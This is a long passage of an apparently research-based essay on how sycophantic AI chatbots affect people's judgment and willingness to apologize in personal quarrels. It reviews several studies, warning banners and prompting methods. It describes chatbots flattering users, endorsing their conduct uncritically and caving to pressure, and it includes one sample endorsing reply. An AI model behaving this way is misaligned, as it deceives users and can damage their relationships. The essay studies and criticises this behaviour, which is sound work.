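People who have used chatbots for years may have learned not to take their approval at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far 102 models lean towards the user and also ran an experiment with 1,510 American adults. Each participant faced ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

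The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, because 62% of the arguments it raised favored the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot, which favored the participant's leaning in 77% of its arguments, left the two sides about as far apart as if they had not chatted. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the sides further apart.

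Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and correct for it, in line with Bayes' rule, so that only flattery beyond what they expect influences them. After an ordinary chat, people who used AI at least weekly were less attached to their first leaning than people who used it less often, which would fit with experience teaching people to discount approval. The share of arguments on the user's side predicted a chat's effect better than flattering language did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people respond more to the content of a reply than to its compliments.

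If the same were true of quarrels, approval would explain little of the gap in Study 3. But more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, whereas Cheng and colleagues instructed theirs to treat the user's conduct as justified throughout. The more sycophantic chatbot is a closer match to theirs, but even it did not push people further apart than no chat did.

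The decisions themselves may matter more. Giving a stranger $1 instead of $2 reveals little about a person's character, while leaving a brother out of a party might reveal more. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects when people's identity is at stake, and mention interpersonal conflict as a possible case.

### Perceived objectivity and source labels

In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser was. Compared with criticism, endorsement raised rightness ratings and lowered repair intention more when participants thought the adviser was more objective. The coefficients for this extra effect were 0.72 for rightness and −0.52 for repair intention. The evidence account predicts this pattern, because approval from an impartial judge should be stronger evidence of being right. Participants also often described the endorsing chatbots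 as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

However, participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because they found its verdict convincing. Cheng and colleagues also measured how close participants thought the adviser and the user were, but they single out objectivity as strengthening the effect. A friendlier tone made no detectable difference in Study 2a. Together, these findings support the evidence account slightly more than the idea that people are responding to warmth.

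In Study 2b, half of the participants believed that the reply came from another person and half that it came from an AI, although everyone read AI-written text. Participants trusted the supposed human more, rating its moral integrity about 1.1 points higher and its competence about 0.6 points higher. But the label did not significantly affect how right they felt, their repair intention, or the size of the gap between endorsement and criticism. Judging from the intervals for the main effects, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a half-point change in that gap.

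People can trust one adviser more than another without being more influenced by it. Under Bayes' rule, the weight they should give an adviser's approval depends on a narrower judgment than overall trust: how much more likely the adviser is to approve of good conduct than of bad. The sister might think that a stranger on the internet has more integrity than a chatbot but is no better at judging family quarrels. In that case, labeling the verdict as the stranger's or the chatbot's should not change how much weight she gives it.

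Labels may matter more when they reveal a motive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised people's support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 0.15 standard deviations, and 98% of participants who saw the label remembered it. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce persuasion. People presumably already know that a chatbot is an AI, but learning that it is meant to persuade them gives them new information about how much to believe it.

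### Warning people about sycophancy

A warning that a chatbot flatters its users should also be useful to them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such warnings on 2,610 people who discussed their own conflicts with the endorsing chatbot. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation, and a fourth saw none. The first banner identified the chatbot as an AI. The second added that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

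The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. They did not significantly change perceived responsiveness, the feeling of being understood, validated and cared for by the listener.

No banner significantly changed self-perceived rightness or repair intention either. But the team had set a stricter test in advance. They would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of d = 0.15. For rightness, a lower rating counted as an improvement.

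| Banner | Rightness: effect and interval | Repair intention: effect and interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06), touches the bound | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14), stays inside |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03), crosses | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17), crosses |
| Sycophancy and its harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02), crosses | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09), stays inside |

Only two of the six intervals clearly pass the test. Ibrahim and colleagues are right that the warnings did not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence, but their stronger claim that no warning "meaningfully" did so goes too far. The plain sycophancy warning fails the test on both outcomes, so it may still have a small benefit.

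The bound is also wide compared with the influence there may have been to remove. The experiment can't measure that influence because every group talked to the endorsing chatbot. If approval accounts for half of the gap in Study 3, the influence on repair intention would be only about 0.13, so a warning could cancel it completely and still produce an improvement smaller than 0.15.

Even a perfect warning would only return the sister to what she thought before the chat. If she already believed she was right, ignoring the chatbot would give her no reason to apologize.

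Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, a feeling the warnings did not weaken. The results are compatible with this but test it poorly, because the warnings hardly changed how objective people thought the chatbot was. Even if rightness ratings depended entirely on perceived objectivity, a fall of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived objectivity should lower them by no more than about 0.11. The estimated falls in rightness ratings for the two warnings were 0.08 and 0.09, which is roughly what the evidence account predicts, though the intervals also include no effect.

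Another difficulty is that the responsiveness questionnaire asked whether the chatbot made participants feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Someone who has read that a chatbot will validate her has no reason to deny afterwards that it did, so a stable score doesn't show that feeling this way changed her mind.

The researchers also offer two explanations that don't involve feeling understood. People may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they have been flattered themselves. The sister, for example, might think that the chatbot flatters many people but was right about her. A warning may also make people feel that they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more.

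People are not always more influenced by a chatbot that they feel treats them well. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots that varied in how sycophantic they were. On average, they rated the most sycophantic chatbot 4.47 for respect and an objective one 3.66, but their confidence did not rise significantly more with one chatbot than with another (p = 0.30). The conversations were about opinions on set topics, so the findings may not apply well to people who want to hear that they treated someone well. Still, if respect made a chatbot persuasive, one would expect some sign of it here.

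### Feeling understood by a chatbot

The best evidence on how feeling understood affects people comes from the five main studies in Ibrahim and colleagues' paper on chatbots and close relationships. When these studies test an affirming chatbot's effects, they compare it with a neutral one, so criticism from the comparison chatbot can't explain the differences.

In the first study, 228 people reported what they wanted from a conversation about a personal situation. They wanted understanding and care much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77). In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with a chatbot. Those who used an affirming version felt more understood and cared for than those who used a neutral one (d = 0.54). They also rated their chatbot higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39).

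In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice before they talked to a chatbot. Those who got the affirming chatbot felt more strongly afterwards that they had talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). They also expected it to take more effort to be understood by the person they had named (d = 0.18).

This suggests that a chatbot could prevent an apology without changing anyone's mind about the quarrel. If the sister feels she has already talked it through, she may not ring her mother, who would have told her to take her brother out to dinner. But the study measured only what people expected of a conversation with a confidant, not whether they later had one. It also did not cover conversations with the other person in a quarrel.

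The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. People with the affirming chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent no less time with others. This difference in satisfaction was statistically related to how well the chatbot understood participants, in their view, compared with the people in their lives. Participants in the neutral group felt noticeably better understood by people than by the chatbot, but this gap almost disappeared in the affirming group.

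The evidence account does not easily explain why certainty did not differ significantly between these two groups, since people who take approval as evidence should become surer of themselves. Participants may have learned to discount approval, or they may have read it into the neutral chatbot's replies too.

The affirming chatbot also reduced people's preference for asking friends and family for advice instead of an AI. Feeling understood accounted statistically for 59% of this change, while certainty did not help explain it. In the fifth study, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% chose to continue with the affirming one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best. So feeling understood helps explain why people go back to a chatbot, but not necessarily why they believe its verdict on a quarrel.

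The five studies show that affirmation changes how people feel about a chatbot and about their other relationships. None of them measured apology or the intention to repair a relationship, so it is still unknown whether those feelings make anyone less willing to make amends.

### Responsive partners and humility

Research on human relationships gives a reason to expect the opposite. In 2018, the psychologist Harry Reis and colleagues reported that people who feel understood and valued by someone close to them show more intellectual humility, meaning they more readily recognize their limitations and consider that they might be wrong. In Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, Reis argues that this is because people who feel accepted have less need to inflate their opinion of themselves. On this view, a sister who felt understood should find it easier to admit she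 had been unkind.

The team ran three experiments. To make people feel more or less valued, they asked some to write about a time when a partner had been responsive and others about a time when a partner had not. In another version, participants listed either two or ten kind things their partner had done in the past week. Listing two is easy, but listing ten is so hard that people start to wonder whether their partner is kind.

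People who felt more valued were less likely to rate themselves above the average student on traits such as "faithful" and "imaginative". They claimed less credit for household chores and were less likely to insist that they had known the answer to a trivia question all along. In a two-week diary study, students described themselves as more open to opposing views on days when they felt understood.

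Like Cheng and colleagues' experiments, these compared two opposite conditions, so the difference may have arisen because feeling unappreciated made people less humble, not because feeling appreciated made them more humble. None of the experiments involved an offense either, although claiming less credit for the washing-up is at least a small concession to another person.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same benefit in their three-week study and did not find it. People showed almost the same intellectual humility after using the affirming chatbot as after using the neutral one (d = 0.01). With around 340 people assigned to each group, the study could not rule out an effect of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Affirmation made people feel more understood by the chatbot but not by other humans.

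The way people come to feel understood probably matters. Reis's participants thought about how a partner had treated them, which, like writing about an unrelated value, did not tell them who was right in any dispute. An affirming chatbot makes people feel understood partly by agreeing with them, and that agreement could cancel any benefit of feeling understood.

In *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility*, Davis, Lemay and colleagues (2025) studied 498 people and found that the same person's humility varied considerably from one relationship to another. Respect for the other person was one predictor of humility. If this holds for siblings, the sister's respect for her brother may matter more than how well a chatbot seems to understand her.

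### Friends who take sides

Friends and partners can have much the same effect as an affirming chatbot. *Validation of Negativity* (Lemay, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies of people who confided in someone close to them about a conflict with an outsider. Confidants who felt close to the person wanted to be supportive, which led them to agree with the person's negative view of the outsider. People took this agreement as a sign of understanding and care, so they kept confiding. They also judged the outsider more harshly and became less willing to forgive the outsider and less committed to that relationship.

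If people experience agreement as understanding, it will be hard to tell whether a chatbot influences them by giving a verdict or by making them feel understood. A reply that tells the sister she was right does both. To find out which matters, researchers would need some replies that show a detailed understanding of her position but disagree with her, and others that agree with her perfunctorily.

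The Conversation's article for general readers on this research, *The dark side of supportive relationships*, reports that 56% of people whose partners had taken their side said they avoided the other person in the conflict, compared with 19% of those whose partners had not. The first group was also more likely to want to see the other person "hurt and miserable" (20% compared with 6%). These percentages may exaggerate the effect of the support, because someone who was seriously mistreated is likely to get more sympathy from a partner and also to have better reasons to stay away. The research's three experiments are better evidence that validation contributes to the hostility, although the percentages don't show how much.

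The confidants in Lemay and colleagues' research agreed that the other person had behaved badly, while Cheng and colleagues' chatbot mostly approved of what the user had done. This may be why friends made people think worse of their adversaries, while the affirming chatbot did not increase blame in the experiment with 1,099 people. A friend may also know the other person and have her own complaints about them.

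The outcomes also differ. Lemay and colleagues studied forgiveness, which is up to the person who feels wronged, whereas an apology is up to the person who did the wrong. In many quarrels, both people feel wronged and both did something wrong. The sister left her brother out, and then he made a scene. If a friend persuades her that the scene was unforgivable, she may decide to wait for his apology before offering her own.

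## Supporting people without clearing them of fault

A good friend could comfort the sister who left her brother off the party list and still not tell her she was right. A chatbot might do the same by acknowledging her feelings, asking questions, bringing up her brother's point of view or encouraging her to be kinder to herself. The evidence for each approach is indirect, because none of the studies measured how such replies affect users' willingness to make amends. More apologies are also not always better, since some people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have nothing to apologize for.

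### When less apology is right

Sometimes the user did nothing wrong. A chatbot reply that makes such a person less willing to apologize corrects a mistake, but it would still lower Cheng and colleagues' repair score, which measures willingness to make amends whether or not the person owes any.

Other people apologize out of habit, to end any tension. If the sister does this, she may have already apologized to her brother several times, and a chatbot that urges her to consider her part in the quarrel gives her a reason to apologize again.

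The most serious case arises when someone who mistreats a user demands an apology from her. Suppose the brother reads his sister's messages, decides which friends she may see and shouts until she says sorry. Apologizing for the party would concede that she needed his permission to hold it, and might make his next demand harder to refuse. She needs help thinking about her safety more than help wording an apology.

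All of these women could send a chatbot nearly the same message: "I had a small birthday party without my brother and he's furious. Was I wrong?" A woman who is afraid of her brother may not mention it, out of shame or because she is used to it. A bully may sincerely describe himself as the injured party. The chatbot cannot watch the siblings together or call a relative who knows them both.

The brother may also be consulting a chatbot. One woman interviewed for *ASIDE* warned that couples could end up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict" without understanding each other any better. She said her partner's chatbot, which had only his side of the story, had made their quarrel worse.

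Disapproving of everyone would not solve the problem. If 60 of every 100 users were in the wrong, a chatbot that always approved would misjudge 60, and one that always disapproved would misjudge 40. Neither would help a user find out whether she was in the wrong. Constant disapproval would probably do the most harm to people who blame themselves too readily, because they would be the quickest to believe it.

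Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of models before release, using measures such as theirs. A model that told every user they were wrong would get a perfect score of 0% for action endorsement, so an audit would also need to include conflicts in which the user behaved well. A search in December 2026 found no study of how chatbots affect people who apologize compulsively or under pressure.

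### Two replies to the sister

The two replies below answer the sister's original question. The first endorses her actions, and the second supports her without judging them. The sentences that differ are in bold.

> It makes sense that you were angry when his message arrived. You wanted a small, happy evening, and it ended in a quarrel. **You did nothing wrong. It was your birthday, and you were entitled to keep it small. You can be sorry he's upset without owing him an apology.** You don't have to answer him tonight. **When you do, you could explain that you wanted a small party and leave it there.**

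> It makes sense that you were angry when his message arrived. You wanted a small, happy evening, and it ended in a quarrel. **I've only heard your side, so I don't know yet whether you were wrong to leave him out. Do you usually invite him, and are you ever afraid of how he'll react? Finding out from the photographs may have hurt him, but only he can tell you. If you did treat him badly, most people do that to someone they love at some point, and you can put it right.** You don't have to answer him tonight. **If you feel safe talking to him, you could ask what upset him most before you decide whether to apologize.**

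In the supportive reply, the AI says that it has not decided whether the user was at fault. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This statement might prevent that, though nobody has tested it.

The chatbot should also be willing to give an opinion once the sister has answered. If she says that she has never been afraid of him, and that she invited every other relative and told them to keep it quiet, the chatbot has good grounds to say that she treated him unkindly. Asking more questions at that point would just be a more polite way of avoiding disagreement.

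An experiment comparing these two replies would hold emotional validation constant but change several other things at once. To learn which of them matters, researchers would have to add the questions, the brother's perspective and the kinder view of mistakes one at a time.

### Whether comfort requires agreement

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Scientific American that chatbots' flattery is subtle and "makes us feel good". *In defense of social friction*, her commentary on the study by Cheng and colleagues, defends the less comfortable side of dealing with other people. In the quarrel about the party, for example, the brother's message was unpleasant for his sister to read, but she learned from it that she had hurt him. If a chatbot talks her out of her discomfort, she may never find out why the party mattered to him.

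However, friction is useful only when people learn something from it. The sister can learn from her brother how he felt, but a chatbot instructed to disapprove of everyone makes users uncomfortable without giving them any information. She would also be better off with less friction if her brother shouted until he got an apology.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that less sycophancy may improve people's judgment but warns that it could "diminish the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted by Simanaitis, 2026, in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). He calls balancing support and disagreement an open challenge, particularly with vulnerable people.

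In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed on the need to separate the effects of emotional validation from those of other factors. They pointed to their experiment on tone, but it did not test emotional validation on its own, so Meng's question about empathy remains open.

The reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, adds that people use the same AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, and have different expectations about agreement in each role. If the sister asks the AI only to check the spelling in her message to her brother, she may not expect an opinion on whether to send it.

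Some evidence supports Meng's concern. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers narrowed 30 initial statements to eight, which fall into three groups. The table shows how closely each group was related to ratings of the chatbot's empathy and trustworthiness in the second and third studies (291 and 295 participants).

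| Facet of sycophancy | Example statement about the chatbot | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 0.34 and 0.34 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 0.09 and −0.06 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.24 and 0.25 |

Chatbots that agreed more seemed more empathic, but those that flattered more did not, and people trusted them less. A developer could therefore probably cut compliments without making a chatbot seem colder, but cutting agreement might make it seem less empathic. That effect might not be large, because differences in agreement account for only about 12% of the variation in empathy ratings (a correlation of 0.34).

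The chatbots in these two studies were told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. None was told to show understanding without agreeing, so the correlations do not measure how empathic such a chatbot would seem. The raters were also onlookers, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder to notice for the person receiving it, who may just think the chatbot is right.

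In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models can acknowledge feelings without giving way on the facts. They argue that *ELEPHANT* and similar tests can count appropriate warmth as a failure, which could push developers towards cold, dismissive models. Their own test gives each conversation two scores. One measures sycophancy, such as unearned praise or a change of position without new evidence. The other measures whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user.

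One of their examples is a team leader who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model passes both parts if it acknowledges her frustration and tells her that a missed deadline does not prove intent. It fails on sycophancy if it changes its answer because she writes "I need you to take my side", and on acknowledgment if it ignores her frustration or calls her "traumatized". If she produces a message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose, the model should change its answer, and it also fails if it keeps disagreeing with her.

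In each of 500 scenarios, an AI playing the user sent five messages to the model being tested and got five replies, and a third model scored the conversation. The researchers ran eight models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the share of conversations that each of two models failed. The sycophancy figures come from 390 scenarios and the acknowledgment figures from the other 110.

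| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: acknowledgment | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: acknowledgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling the eight models to be accurate made all of them much less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging users. When the instructions also asked for warmth, the models kept most of the reduction in sycophancy and avoided nearly all of the loss in acknowledgment. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can combine support with honesty, but Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined instructions to suit their scoring rules and do not present the result as an independent test.

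The results also show that, under ordinary instructions, the most common failure was giving in to pressure, which happened in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average. Of the sycophantic passages that the scoring model cited, 94% came after the first reply. A chatbot might give the supportive reply above at first, then tell the sister that she did nothing wrong once she writes "I just need someone on my side". Failures of both kinds were most common in conversations about family, friends and social life.

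Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement published in January 2026 of how the model should behave, calls for much the same combination. Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things compassionately, but should not mislead people. *FIGS* suggests that models can follow instructions like this fairly well. But it measured only what the models wrote to simulated users, so it is still unknown whether a real person who felt acknowledged would be readier to apologize.

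### Asking before judging

Asking questions may bring out facts that the user left out, such as whether she is afraid of her brother. It also lets the chatbot respond without yet approving of anything. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that when a user asks something like whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than simply give an answer.

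*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence, though for a different kind of question. It tested what happens when a model turns the user's statement into a question and then answers it. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, in 11 forms each, including a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

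Statements drew more sycophancy than questions, which drew almost none, and the scores rose further as the user sounded more certain. The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy that statements produced. They told the model not to be sycophantic, told it to rewrite the statement as a question before answering, or had a separate model do the rewriting so that the answering model saw only the question.

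The published coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, and the difference between two of them converts into a ratio of odds:

odds ratio = exp(coefficient with the change − coefficient without it)

| Approach | Coefficient | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.13 | 1 |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Same model rewrites the statement | 0.16 | 0.38 |
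| Separate model rewrites the statement | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Rewriting worked better than the direct instruction, perhaps because it removed clues about what the user wanted to hear. The sister could rewrite her own message by replacing "I was right to keep the party small" with "Was it fair to leave my brother out?"

Rewording a statement as a question may help less with quarrels than with opinions about language and love. People who post on r/AmITheAsshole already ask a question, and models still cleared about half of the writers whom readers had blamed. Ending with a question doesn't make the writer's account less one-sided. Rewording can also have the opposite effect, as in the Reddit case described earlier, where a denial of fault made most of the models harsher.

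Dubois and colleagues used artificial prompts and single replies. They warn that rewriting could alter what users mean or make a chatbot seem less empathic when users want reassurance. They did not test a chatbot that asks the user questions. Such a chatbot would have to get the missing facts from the person who left them out, so its questions would need to be specific. The sister would be more likely to notice the problem if asked "Who else in the family did you invite?" than "Is there anything else I should know?"

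### Raising the other person's view

A chatbot can mention the brother's side without taking it. This might counter the tendency of affirming replies to focus on the user, and remind the sister that there is someone to make amends to. The main risk is that the chatbot will guess his side wrong, so it may help most by suggesting what she could ask him.

*ASIDE* surveyed 90 young adults in relationships. Of those who had turned to AI after a conflict, about 56% used it to infer what the other person was doing or thinking, and about 64% wanted emotional relief. These aims can conflict, since someone who is still upset may not want to hear about the other person's side. One interviewee preferred an AI that acknowledged the user's emotions first and raised the partner's perspective once the user had calmed down.

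The researchers built a system that turns a couple's argument by text message into a cartoon scene, with thought bubbles showing the AI's guesses about what each partner felt. Each partner corrects the guesses about their own thoughts and then, separately, those about the other's. They then watch the scene together and compare what each of them felt with what the other had assumed.

In early trials with three couples, the researchers had people interpret their partner's feelings before their own. Some people projected their own feelings onto the partner, and for some, thinking about the partner softened their feelings before they had recorded them, so the researchers reversed the order. This suggests that the sister could describe her own anger before she tries to explain her brother's, although three couples are very slight evidence. Softer feelings may also be what one wants from someone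 who owes an apology.

Ten couples then used the finished system and described it as a way to step back from their argument without disengaging from it. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), people who talked with their partner through a chatbot said it encouraged them to validate each other's feelings instead of dwelling on who was right. Both studies rely on what couples reported. In both, the other person was also present and could object, which is not the case when someone talks to a chatbot alone.

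Asking someone to consider the other person's side could also do harm. A woman whose brother controls her has probably spent years considering his point of view, and being asked to do so again could sound like advice to give in. A chatbot should therefore first ask whether she feels safe with him.

### Encouraging self-compassion

Self-compassion means treating one's own failures with kindness, seeing mistakes as part of being human, and accepting painful thoughts without denying or exaggerating them. Vazeou-Nieuwenhuis and Schumann (2018), in *Self-compassionate and apologetic?*, point out that it could make people more or less willing to apologize. The sister might find her mistake easier to face if she didn't think it made her a terrible person. Or she might decide that everyone forgets someone now and then, and feel no need to make amends.

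In one survey, 1,272 American students reported how they usually treat themselves when things go wrong, how willing they are to apologize, and how they would react to various misdeeds. Students who scored one point higher on a five-point self-compassion scale scored, on average, 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale of willingness to apologize (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.50). The correlation was modest, at 0.22.

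Part of the reason seemed to be that self-compassionate students were less inclined to hide when ashamed, for instance by leaving work early after a public mistake. This difference statistically accounted for about a sixth of the link. Self-compassion was not related to guilt, which is encouraging because the main way it might discourage people from making amends is by reducing their guilt. But the students answered everything in one survey, and people who like to think well of themselves may exaggerate both their self-compassion and their readiness to apologize.

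Experiments are better evidence, but their results conflict. In 2012, Juliana Breines and Serena Chen asked people to think about something they had done wrong. Those who then wrote to themselves with kindness and understanding were more motivated to make amends and avoid doing it again than people who wrote about their good qualities or about something pleasant. The comparison with good qualities suggests that self-compassion motivates amends more than a compliment does.

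However, in Woodyatt and Wenzel's research on self-forgiveness, described earlier, offenders who practiced self-compassion did no more to make amends. Breines and Chen measured motivation straight after the exercise, while Woodyatt and Wenzel followed recent offenders for longer. Self-compassion may produce good intentions that fade, or it may help only some offenders, such as those whose shame keeps them away from the person they hurt.

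Vazeou-Nieuwenhuis and Schumann suggest that very high self-compassion could reduce apologies for minor offenses, which are easy to excuse. It might also reduce apologies from people who don't sincerely feel responsible. Apologizing less would be bad if the sister were fooling herself, but good if she apologizes whenever anyone is annoyed with her.

In all of this research, people reported on or practiced self-compassion without a chatbot prompting it. The chatbot's wording could easily matter. "Everyone leaves someone out sometimes" might sound to the sister like permission, whereas "most people hurt someone they love at some point, and you can put it right" assumes there may be something to put right. An experiment could show people one of these sentences after they describe a quarrel, then check a week later whether they had contacted the other person.
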